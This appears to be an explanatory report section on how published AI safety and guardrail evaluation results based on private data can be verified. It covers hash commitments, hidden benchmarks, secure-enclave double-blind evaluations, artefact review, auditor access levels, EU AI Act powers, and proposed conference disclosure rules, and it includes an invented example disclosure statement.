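Each card identifies the exact part of the test that produced a score. For a claim that a model scored 0.994 on "MATH", for example, it lists the particular 500-question version, a subject within it and the scoring rule. The same detail would help with a claim about "ToxicChat", since testers don't all use its data and labels the same way.

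The cards also warn readers about four things: missing settings, incomplete documentation, who reported the score, and whether it is comparable with other scores. Reuel and colleagues applied them to more than 101,000 published results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks:

- 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result.
- The median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the fields.
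- For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result.
- Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

The last two figures are the most relevant to a company's private test. Scores often change when someone else runs the test, and usually nobody else has reported a score. The first figure may overstate the problem, because a setting that appears in a paper could count as missing if it was never entered in the database. The figures also cover AI models in general, not safety tools.

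### Publishing a hash before the test

A fuller report can't show that the company settled on its test set before it saw the results, but a cryptographic hash can help. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one comma in the file produces a completely different code. The company publishes the hash of its test set file before running the test and keeps the file private. If it later shows the file to an auditor, the auditor can recompute the hash and check whether it matches the published one.

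This is a simple form of what cryptographers call a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) lists the two properties a commitment needs: hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the file, and binding, meaning nobody can feasibly produce a different file that matches it.

A plain hash may fail to hide a short file. A file of 20 yes-or-no labels has only 2²⁰ (about a million) possible versions, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. To prevent this, the company adds a long random number to the file before computing the hash and keeps the number secret until the check.

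A company could still publish hashes for ten test sets and report only the one with the best score, or run the test before publishing the hash. The paper should therefore say when the company published the hash, when it first ran the test, and how many test sets it published hashes for.

*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a benchmark of medical-physics calculations, uses a secret key to generate its 1,200 test items and a published hash to fix the numbers in them. After the test runs, Nusrat discovered that some items about radiation shielding misstated an official report or left a point open. The hash had worked as intended, but it had fixed these faulty items along with the good ones. The four best models had nine answers marked wrong, four of which followed the official report. Nusrat kept the original scores and published the effect of the faults.

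Hashes are also much less informative if the method is secret. *A Frozen 12B Beats Frontier Models on Verified Work* (2026) came with hashes of 41 result files, and the developers will show the files to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. They deliberately left the method, architecture and configuration out of the report. Someone who sees the files can confirm that nobody has altered them since publication, but the hashes don't show that the tests were fair.

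A company can also use the same hashed test set for several years to show that its tool has improved, but readers still need to know what the test contains. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), which discusses this use, calls results on a private benchmark "information-free in a vacuum".

### Submitting systems to a hidden test

Nusrat also scores other people's models on the secret items when asked. A company with a private test set could do the same for guardrail models. A competitor that disputed a published comparison could then submit its own tool with the settings it recommends.

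Outsiders could also learn about the test itself. If someone submitted a filter that flags everything, its precision would equal the share of harmful items in the test set, which the paper may not have disclosed.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a larger hidden test called AILuminate. According to MLCommons, it covers 12 categories of hazard, with 12,000 public practice prompts per language and another 12,000 private prompts for the official test. MLCommons' *Technical Users* says developers can use the practice tests internally but can publish only official results under the MLCommons name.

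Limiting official attempts is important because a developer who makes more attempts is more likely to get a high score by luck. Suppose a developer submits ten versions of a filter, each with a true recall of 90%, to a test with 200 harmful prompts. The best of the ten would score about 93% on average, even though no version is better than the others. Whoever runs a hidden test should therefore publish the number of attempts with each score.

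The test also needs maintenance. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) describes the need for a steady supply of varied new prompts, quality checks on each prompt and on the whole set, and records that an auditor could inspect. A small company may find maintaining the test harder than writing it.

Users of a hidden test have to trust its owner to label the items correctly and treat every tool alike. If a tool is available only as a hosted model, the owner also has to trust the tool's developer, who could save the test prompts and later train on them by accident.

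### Keeping the model and the test private from each other

Contracts and promises not to store prompts reduce this risk. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a technical solution that uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts. It works in four steps:

1. One party starts the enclave, and both ask the chip for a signed hash of the software running inside it.
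2. Each party compares this with the hash of software it has inspected. A match shows that nobody has substituted another program.
3. The developer sends the model and the evaluator sends the prompts, both encrypted. Either can hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts may use only approved functions that can't send data out.
4. The enclave runs the test, gives the evaluator the overall scores and shuts down.

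The team tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way on some of AILuminate's private prompts and on a private set from Singapore's AI safety institute. Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the prompts.

The method assumes that the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer won't collude. In this pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators depended heavily on the chip manufacturers. An independent cloud provider would make the arrangement more convincing. The pilot was also a new test of a Google model, not a check of results Google had already published.

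An enclave could also check a company's own claim. In Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues' *Attestable Audits* (2025), the enclave signs a record that ties a score to hashes of the model, the test code and the data. The record would prove that a specific filter got that score on a specific test set, but not that the test set's labels were right.

The extra computing and expense depend on the hardware. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5% on a recent graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), about 48 times the $0.12 for a graphics chip without an enclave. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 matches the ratio for ordinary processors without an enclave. At the prototype's speed, a test that used 300,000 tokens would cost about $17 and take 45 hours, instead of 36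 cents and 25 minutes. Most companies could easily afford that, but the delay might be a problem.

### ACM's artefact badges

Reviewers can learn more if they can open the files. Many computing conferences have committees that do this, and ACM awards five badges for the results:

| Badge | What it means |
|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The artefacts are in a public archive |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | Reviewers found them complete, documented and usable |
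| Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable | They are also well structured and easy for others to reuse |
| Results Reproduced | Another team obtained the results with the authors' artefacts |
| Results Replicated | Another team obtained the results without the authors' artefacts |

*Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) points out that only the last two badges mean that someone has verified the results. A guardrail paper with a Functional badge may still report the wrong recall, even if its code is excellent.

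Authors can earn the Functional and Reusable badges without publishing their artefacts, as long as reviewers can inspect them. For OSDI 2020, an operating systems conference, USENIX accepted unpublished artefacts and had the committee keep them confidential. POPL, a programming languages conference, told its 2021 reviewers not to publicise any part of an artefact or keep it after the review, and told authors they could therefore include data files and proprietary programs.

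A safety team could use such a process to show reviewers its test set, labels and filter. If sharing even a confidential copy would break a promise to customers, the team could let reviewers work on the company's own computers. ACL's industry track has no comparable process.

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, criticise artefact review because it is optional and usually happens after a conference has accepted the paper, so a poor result doesn't affect the decision. They cite a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at four security conferences, in which 40% of the papers had artefacts and only 44% of those artefacts ran. Introducing review committees made no statistically significant difference.

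Artefact evaluation also takes a lot of work. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026) reports that committee members typically review one to three artefacts each, and that the EuroSys conference needed 98 members in 2025. It also notes that the badge criteria don't explain how to check an artefact, so reviewers apply their own standards.

#### Signed records of a run

Keita and Homan propose adding a record that ties the published numbers to an actual run. Their program, K-Veritas, monitors an experiment without reading the data. It records hashes of the code, settings and output, along with processor and memory use, and an independent service signs the record. If an author later changes a number, the signature no longer matches.

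This appeals to companies with private data because they don't have to share anything confidential. The record also includes the number of runs, even failed ones, so readers can see whether the authors picked the best of several. But it omits any runs the authors made without the program, and the program might not catch a script that did heavy computation and then printed an invented score. Since the program has no access to the data, it also can't detect wrong labels or an unrepresentative test set.

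### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor can rerun the evaluation, question the staff and decide whether the test was suitable in the first place. How much this achieves depends on access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels. They match these to the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which doesn't define them in detail:

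| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Standard in the Code | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send inputs and read outputs | Minimal | "best practice" | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internal values, such as the probabilities of possible words | Substantial | "the state of the art" | A large gain in ability |
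| AL3 | White-box: full access, including the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | "more innovative" | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

How much time outside evaluators get also matters. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Some other evaluators have had more than 20 working days.

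An auditor checking a guardrail model's recall probably needs information about the test more than deep access to the model. With the test set, the labels and black-box access, the auditor could recompute the published figure. With grey-box access to the model's scores, they could also measure how recall changes with the threshold. White-box access would be most useful for searching for new ways to evade the model.

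Deeper access creates security risks, since an auditor could leak the company's methods or carry knowledge from one client to another. Company staff also have to set up and supervise the access. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these problems with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and a dedicated contact person.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use a different scale, which describes how much confidence an audit justifies. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to whole companies as well as individual models. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all frontier model developers. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. At AAL-4,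 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

They also want auditors to choose their own measures. An auditor who only recomputes a company's score may confirm that it was calculated correctly but miss that the test was badly chosen. Audit reports should state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, because a model update can make those conclusions outdated within days.

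It is hard for auditors to stay independent when the company they audit pays them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and wait for a set period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Auditors can also protect their independence by controlling the publication of their findings. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models before release, has published some of its reports separately from the developers and plans to keep doing so when that helps transparency.

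### SecureBio's retest of o3

SecureBio also helped check a result that a company had already published. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, scored 59% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the same as the older o1. The test measures how well models find problems in laboratory procedures, and a high score suggests that a model could help someone do dangerous work. OpenAI's result therefore seemed to show no increase in this risk.

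OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later tested o3 and o1 on a harder version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. This time o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues, who describe the case, conclude that o3 was meaningfully better and that the easier version may have been unable to show it.

SecureBio didn't need OpenAI's records, because it had written the questions and could test both models itself. Its retest undermined the inference that equal scores meant equal ability. It doesn't show that OpenAI's 59% was wrong, because OpenAI had used an early set of questions and SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out. Reed and colleagues also note that OpenAI's report gave no labelled confidence intervals for this test.

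Outsiders could check this result because they had both the test and access to the models. If a company kept its filter and test set private, outsiders wouldn't have access to either unless the company cooperated or a regulator required it to.

### What EU regulators can demand

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. For models that pose systemic risks, the documentation must include a detailed description of the provider's evaluation methods and results.

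If this isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers cover general-purpose models, and a small filter that only classifies messages probably isn't one. The Commission could still ask about the filter if it were a safeguard for a general-purpose model under investigation.

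The Commission's access to evidence doesn't extend to scientists in general. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so an expert who examined a private test set for the Commission couldn't freely publish it. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms, but the AI Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models.

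A regulator's review also has a different purpose from a scientist's. The Commission might conclude that a company has met its legal duties without checking whether its filter is 15 points better than a competitor's. A paper that mentions a regulator's review should state which claims the regulator examined and link to any published decision.

### A model disclosure statement

The following statement is for an invented paper about TellerGuard, a filter for a bank's customer-service chatbot. The bank can't publish its customers' messages.

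| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Main claim | TellerGuard 1.2 catches more harmful messages than the bank's previous filter, with a similar false-positive rate. |
| Test data | 6,000 English messages from January to March 2026. A random sample of 5,025 messages contained 25 harmful ones (0.5%). The test set consists of that sample plus 975 harmful messages from staff reports and searches with three other filters. Harmful messages that staff and all three filters missed are under-represented, so recall may be too high. |
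| Labels | Two employees labelled each message and a third settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa between the first two was 0.81. |
| Results | TellerGuard caught 910 of 1,000 harmful messages (91.0%; 95% interval 89.1% to 92.6%) and wrongly flagged 100 of 5,000 harmless ones (2.0%; 1.6% to 2.4%). If 0.5% of real messages are harmful, about 19% of flagged messages will be. |
| Baseline | The previous filter, a small classifier trained in 2023, caught 720 of the same harmful messages (72.0%) and wrongly flagged 105 harmless ones (2.1%). |
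| Contamination | A search for shared runs of ten words found no test messages in the training data. It could have missed paraphrases. |
| Public material | The full policy, labelling instructions and scoring script, and results on one public dataset with all settings. |
| Withheld material | Messages and their labels, because customers did not agree to publication. Model weights and threshold, because the filter is in use. |
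| Hash | The bank published a SHA-256 hash of the test set and a secret random number on 2 April 2026. It first ran the test on 9 April, ran it once for each filter, and committed to no other test set. |
| Outside check | Two university researchers, named in the paper, spent three days at the bank in May 2026. They recomputed every result on the private test set and relabelled 300 random messages, disagreeing with 12 labels (4%). They did not examine the training data. The bank paid their travel costs and could correct factual errors but not change their conclusions. The appendix contains their signed letter. |
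| Limits of the claim | The test does not cover other languages, other chatbots or deliberate attempts to evade the filter. |
| Further checks | Until May 2028, researchers can submit a filter for scoring on the private test set, up to three times a year. The bank will publish the number of attempts with each score. |

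## Whether conferences should require more disclosure

A company can choose to publish a statement like TellerGuard's, but the industry tracks described earlier don't require one. Stricter rules would give readers more evidence to check, unless companies responded by publishing less.

How much that risk matters depends on how much readers can learn from a paper without its evidence. Suppose they learn half as much as they would from the complete version. A rule requiring disclosure would then help readers as long as authors withdrew fewer than half of the papers. If readers learned 90% as much from an incomplete paper, the rule would do harm once authors withdrew more than 10%. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that nobody would have disclosed the evidence voluntarily and that withdrawn papers never appear anywhere else.

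### The case for permissive industry tracks

ACL's 2026 call for industry papers invites work on real-world systems "irrespective of whether they involve proprietary data". Its topics include negative results, unexpected user behaviour, maintenance of deployed systems and lessons learned. The people who run live systems know most about these subjects, and much of their evidence comes from customers.

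The call for papers gives the example of a study of call-centre transcripts which finds that certain wording makes customers unhappy. The company could hardly publish the transcripts, but other call centres could test the finding on their own calls. Some safety findings could be tested in the same way. If a company reported that its filter began to fail when users misspelt words, other developers could check their own filters without seeing the users' messages. If a conference required the messages, the company would probably publish neither the messages nor the paper.

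This argument is strongest for findings that readers can test themselves. It is much weaker for a claim that a private filter beats a competitor's by 15 points on a private test, because that number is useful only if readers can trust it. The argument also doesn't justify vague descriptions of private data.

ACL's call gives reasons for having an industry track but no evidence that stricter rules would drive companies away. There is some evidence that researchers object to such rules. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) describes the reaction when NeurIPS introduced a code-sharing policy in 2019. Researchers commonly objected that their data was confidential, especially in healthcare and finance, or that their software was proprietary, a particular concern for those in industry. The organisers suggested that researchers with confidential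 data add results on a public dataset. They did not aim for every paper to release code, and said it might be undesirable to release some code, such as scripts that process confidential data.

### Three tiers of disclosure

Vishwarupe and colleagues start from what they call an "evidential inversion". Ordinary machine-learning papers often come with enough material for others to rerun the experiments, while a claim that a powerful model is safe to release may come with only a summary. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside organisations published evaluations, but key parts of the risk assessment remained secret and outsiders still couldn't reproduce the safety results.

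Under their proposal for NeurIPS, authors would assign each safety claim in a paper to one of three tiers:

| Tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release wouldn't create a material risk to safety, security, privacy or legal compliance | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or a substitute, and the exact model version | A full empirical conclusion |
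| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for reviewers, plus a public summary and reasons for each redaction | A strong conclusion with stated qualifications |
| Restricted | Even confidential review isn't possible | The claim, and the reasons why nobody outside can inspect the evidence | Background information only |

Under the restricted tier, authors can keep a claim but have to weaken it. Suppose a company writes that its filter blocks 95% of requests for help with biological weapons and therefore makes a model safe to release. If no outsider can inspect the test, the company could still report the 95% figure as an internal test result, but it couldn't use that figure to argue that the filter is adequate or that the model is ready for release. If the paper's main contribution depended on the restricted result, NeurIPS wouldn't accept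 it as an empirical paper on frontier safety.

Authors might choose a tier to avoid work, so reviewers would check the choice and could ask for a better justification. The confidential panel could also decide that material withheld as sensitive should be public.

The proposal covers papers that make claims about frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. It also covers papers that test a model of any size for certain dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks autonomously.

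Many guardrail papers would therefore fall outside the rule. TellerGuard only classifies messages to a bank, and TikTok's system only moderates videos. The rule would cover a paper arguing that a filter makes a frontier model safe enough to release. A conference could use the same tiers for smaller tools, but it would have to write a broader rule.

### The confidential panel and the three-year plan

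Vishwarupe and colleagues would introduce the system in stages:

1. In the first year, authors would answer five new checklist questions. These ask whether the paper makes a frontier safety claim, which tier each claim belongs to, whether the authors have provided the necessary materials, what exactly they tested, and how uncertain the results are.
2. In the second year, a confidential panel would examine controlled evidence for at most five papers.
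3. In the third year, accepted papers would carry a label for their level of disclosure, and NeurIPS would begin to penalise authors who broke the rules. Penalties would range from a request for revision to rejection without further review. NeurIPS would also invite two other large machine-learning conferences, ICML and ICLR, to adopt the system.

The first year's changes are the easiest part of the proposal to defend. They need no secure computers or new legal agreements, and a conference could extend them to every safety paper with little effort or expense. For most papers, the only extra work would be answering "no" to the first question, though authors who answered "yes" might need several hours.

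The panel would have five to seven members serving three-year terms. The main text restricts membership to academics and staff of national AI safety institutes, but an appendix also admits staff of independent evaluators such as METR. An institute or other trusted organisation would host the evidence, log everyone who opened it and forbid local copies. For each paper, the panel would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence supports the claim.

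Vishwarupe and colleagues include a sample statement about their invented model, Frontier-7B. The panel finds the main claim adequately supported, but notes that the judge model disagreed with most human raters on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample. It also notes that the authors ignored these errors when they compared the result with the danger threshold. Yet the authors' scope statement describes the judge's error rate as "not estimated". A real panel should catch that kind of contradiction, which an ordinary reviewer without the underlying files might miss.

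#### Capture, anonymity and workload

Few people are qualified to review this evidence, and many of them have worked with the companies they would be reviewing. The proposal's safeguards include barring academics from membership if they have received money from a frontier laboratory in the previous 24 months. Members would also have to step aside from reviewing a paper if they had written another with any of its authors in the previous five years.

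These rules could leave too few reviewers. If each of five panel members had a 30% chance of a conflict, about one paper in six would have fewer than three members left. To preserve anonymous review, the panel would also receive its files without the authors' names, so the host, which would know the names, would have to identify members' conflicts for them. A member with access to a model might still recognise whose it was.

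Each paper would take an estimated 40 to 60 hours of panel time, or 200 to 300 hours for five papers. That is roughly 30 to 60 hours per member, which seems feasible for a pilot. Reviewing every safety paper this way would be much harder. ACL's 2026 industry track accepted at least eleven safety and moderation papers, which suggests about 38 submissions at its overall acceptance rate. Reviewing all of them would take 1,500 to 2,300 hours.

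Vishwarupe and colleagues offer a less demanding option for private evidence that isn't dangerous, such as a large set of ordinary test prompts. One qualified reviewer could inspect the evidence and sign the public statement. Most guardrail papers with private data would need only this review.

### Openness by default

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a stricter code of practice. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance and publish their code, data, models and evaluation software unless they could justify an exception. They would also report negative results and have at least one independent team try to disprove any major safety claim.

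Authors could release material in full, release it with redactions, give vetted outsiders access, or release it later. For each restriction, a committee would record who could misuse the material, how much harm they could do, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the risk, which of these options applies, and when to reconsider the decision. Committee members would sign a public log entry describing the withheld material in general terms. Anyone could challenge the decision, and a second committee would review it. At least half of the second committee's members would be new to the case.

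Navaie's system is a good answer to the objection that some evidence is too dangerous to publish. Readers would know who decided to withhold the evidence and whether that decision will ever change, whereas at present a paper may say only that prompts were withheld for safety reasons.

However, the lead researcher sits on the committee that decides whether to restrict the research. Vishwarupe and colleagues' panel would be more independent because authors wouldn't choose or join it. Navaie's form also covers only misuse, although the four levels are meant to protect commercial secrets too. The form doesn't fit material withheld for privacy, such as TellerGuard's test messages.

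Navaie's code has no minimum model size, and its full requirements apply to any safety claim used to justify deployment. It could therefore cover a paper that recommends a small guardrail model for use in a product. This wider scope makes the code more relevant to industry tracks, but also much more burdensome for them.

Navaie examined ten alignment papers to see what researchers already do. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. With only ten papers, the true share with an independent check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie was the only person who coded them. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if authors readily adopt practices that take little effort and avoid those that take a lot. A rule that requires only a limitations section would probably change very little.

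Independent checks could also favour rich companies, which can afford the extra staff and computing. Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety-research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims, and that conferences help authors prepare their files. Without such support, a rule aimed at large companies might mainly exclude small companies and universities.

#### The case for open safety tools

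*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) makes a more practical argument for openness. It came out of a meeting of more than 45 experts that Mozilla and Columbia University held in November 2024. Participants included people from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, universities and non-profit organisations.

They argue that open tools let outsiders look for faults and adapt the tools to other languages and cultures. They also mention unannounced updates and missing scores, two drawbacks of hosted tools covered earlier.

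François and colleagues also compare safety tools with the software that security researchers use to find weaknesses in computer systems. They cite the view of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that publishing such software helps defenders more than attackers, who often obtain it anyway. The comparison fits a testing tool like SAGE better than it fits the exact filter that protects a live product, for the security reasons discussed earlier.

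Their argument supports building and releasing open tools, but they don't propose a conference rule. A company could follow their advice by releasing one filter, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard, and still publish unverifiable results about another.

### Would companies stop submitting?

Vishwarupe and colleagues respond to the objection that companies would leave conferences that required more disclosure. They argue that companies already combine public reports with redactions and private disclosure, and would only need to adapt this practice to a conference format. They also say that readers learn something about a claim if the company can't show its evidence even to a confidential panel. That may be true, but it doesn't show how many companies would leave.

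Navaie replies that a company that discloses more than its competitors takes on a burden they avoid, so few will do it voluntarily. A conference rule places the same burden on everyone who wants to publish there. The rule would work better if several conferences adopted it together, because a company could otherwise submit to the most lenient one.

The NeurIPS code policy provides some evidence. In 2019, NeurIPS told authors of accepted papers with new algorithms that it expected code by the deadline for the final version, but didn't require it. Pineau and colleagues compared the results with those of two other conferences:

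| Conference | Submissions | With code at submission | With code in the final version | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | 4,856 | Not reported | Under 50% | Authors could attach code |
| ICML 2019 | 3,424 | 36% | 67% | Encouraged, and a factor in decisions |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 6,743 | 40% | 74.4% | Expected, but not required |

Submissions to NeurIPS rose by 39% in the year the policy began. Authors from industry often left code out of their first submission, but most reported providing it by the final deadline. Their papers also had a higher acceptance rate than papers from universities. These figures are evidence that conferences can ask for more openness without driving companies away.

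These figures are much weaker evidence about a mandatory rule. Interest in machine learning was growing quickly, so submissions might have risen even faster without the policy. Authors who didn't want to share code could decline. Releasing code is also easier than releasing customers' messages. Defenders of permissive rules can cite the same figures, since code sharing rose sharply without a mandate. Pineau and colleagues themselves concluded that a voluntary policy was sufficient for the time being.

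The benefits are uncertain too. Reviewers confirmed the presence of code in only 71.5% of the submissions whose authors said they had included it, or about 29% of all submissions. In a survey, reviewers reported 5,298 cases in which code was available. They looked at it in 2,255 and found it useful in 1,315, about a quarter of all the cases. About a third of reviewers said the authors' checklist answers were useful. Pineau and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of papers, though later readers may have benefited from code that reviewers ignored.

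Another finding they cite suggests a much less demanding rule. When Edward Raff tried to reproduce the results of 255 papers, he succeeded 85% of the time if the authors helped and 4% if they didn't reply. Authors with sound results may have been more willing to help, so their help may not explain the whole difference. But a conference could require authors to answer technical questions for a year or two after publication, even when their data must stay private.

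### What NeurIPS and ACL require now

NeurIPS has not adopted the three tiers or the confidential panel. Vishwarupe and colleagues published their proposal in May 2026, after the rules for that year's conference were in place, so the lack of adoption isn't evidence that NeurIPS rejected it.

The closest existing rule is in the 2026 call for NeurIPS's Evaluations & Datasets track, which requires authors to release code at submission if their main contribution is a reusable program, such as a benchmark suite or a data generator. The reviewing guideline for evaluation tools is "No code = reject unless a convincing justification is provided". A paper like SAGE would therefore need to include its code, but a paper that mainly analyses existing tools would not, as long as reviewers could assess its claims from the text.

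The same NeurIPS guidelines require new datasets to be available to reviewers. In rare cases, authors can limit access to approved users for ethical or public-interest reasons. In one of the guidelines' examples, reviewers may refer a dataset for testing child safety guardrails for an ethics review if it seems to lack proper access controls. NeurIPS already has a way to handle some dangerous data, then, but the guidelines don't list commercial secrecy as a reason for limiting access. However, a private test set that authors use only to score their own tool may not count as a new dataset.

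NeurIPS (2026) encourages main-track authors to submit code but doesn't require it. Authors must complete a checklist, though answering "no" to a question is usually not a reason for rejection. They must also disclose funding and competing interests from the previous 36 months in the final version, which would help readers of vendor comparisons.

NeurIPS has also strengthened checks on published papers. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* makes the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track of the 2026 conference. The track accepts confirmations as well as failures to reproduce a result, so researchers get credit either way, but they still can't rerun a test without access to the data it used.

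The ACL 2026 and EACL 2027 industry tracks still accept papers that use proprietary data, and they have no disclosure tiers or confidential review. They could change quickly if NeurIPS did, since EMNLP adapted the NeurIPS checklist in 2020, a year after NeurIPS introduced it.

### A trial that could measure deterrence

In 2025, NeurIPS began to require authors in its datasets track to use public repositories and provide standard metadata. *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) reports that growth in submissions was beginning to stabilise, which the chairs associate with a maturing track. The new requirements could also have discouraged some authors, but without a comparison group, submission numbers alone can't show whether they did.

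Navaie proposes a trial in which a conference, funder or laboratory applies the new code to one group of projects and compares them with another group under the existing rules. NeurIPS could probably run such a trial, because its chairs already run randomised experiments on peer review with approval from an ethics board.

To test whether stricter disclosure rules deter companies from submitting papers, a conference could ask teams to register a title and abstract, then randomly assign each company to the current rules or the stricter ones. The organisers would count how many teams in each group submitted a full paper. Randomising after submission would be too late, because companies that disliked the stricter rules would already have stayed away. The organisers would also compare registrations with previous years, in case announcing the trial discouraged some companies from registering.

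If 80% of registered teams normally submitted, the trial would need about 80 papers per group to detect a fall to 60%, and about 290 per group to detect a fall to 70%. These figures assume a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The real numbers would be higher because papers from the same company aren't independent. ACL's industry track received 532 submissions in 2026, which might be enough to detect a large effect if the trial covered every subject. A trial limited to safety papers would take several years.

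Conferences that try stricter disclosure rules should at first require companies to report facts about the test set and give one reviewer confidential access to the data, without requiring public release. A company that refuses to publish its data might still accept these conditions, and a trial that required full release couldn't show whether it would.

The organisers should also find out what happened to papers that teams registered but didn't submit. If a company published the same results as a technical report, readers still got the results, but without peer review. If only 5% more teams withdrew under the stricter rules and most of them published elsewhere, lost knowledge would be a weak argument for permissive rules. If 40% more withdrew and published nothing, the conference would need strong evidence that the remaining papers had become much more useful to justify the stricter rules.
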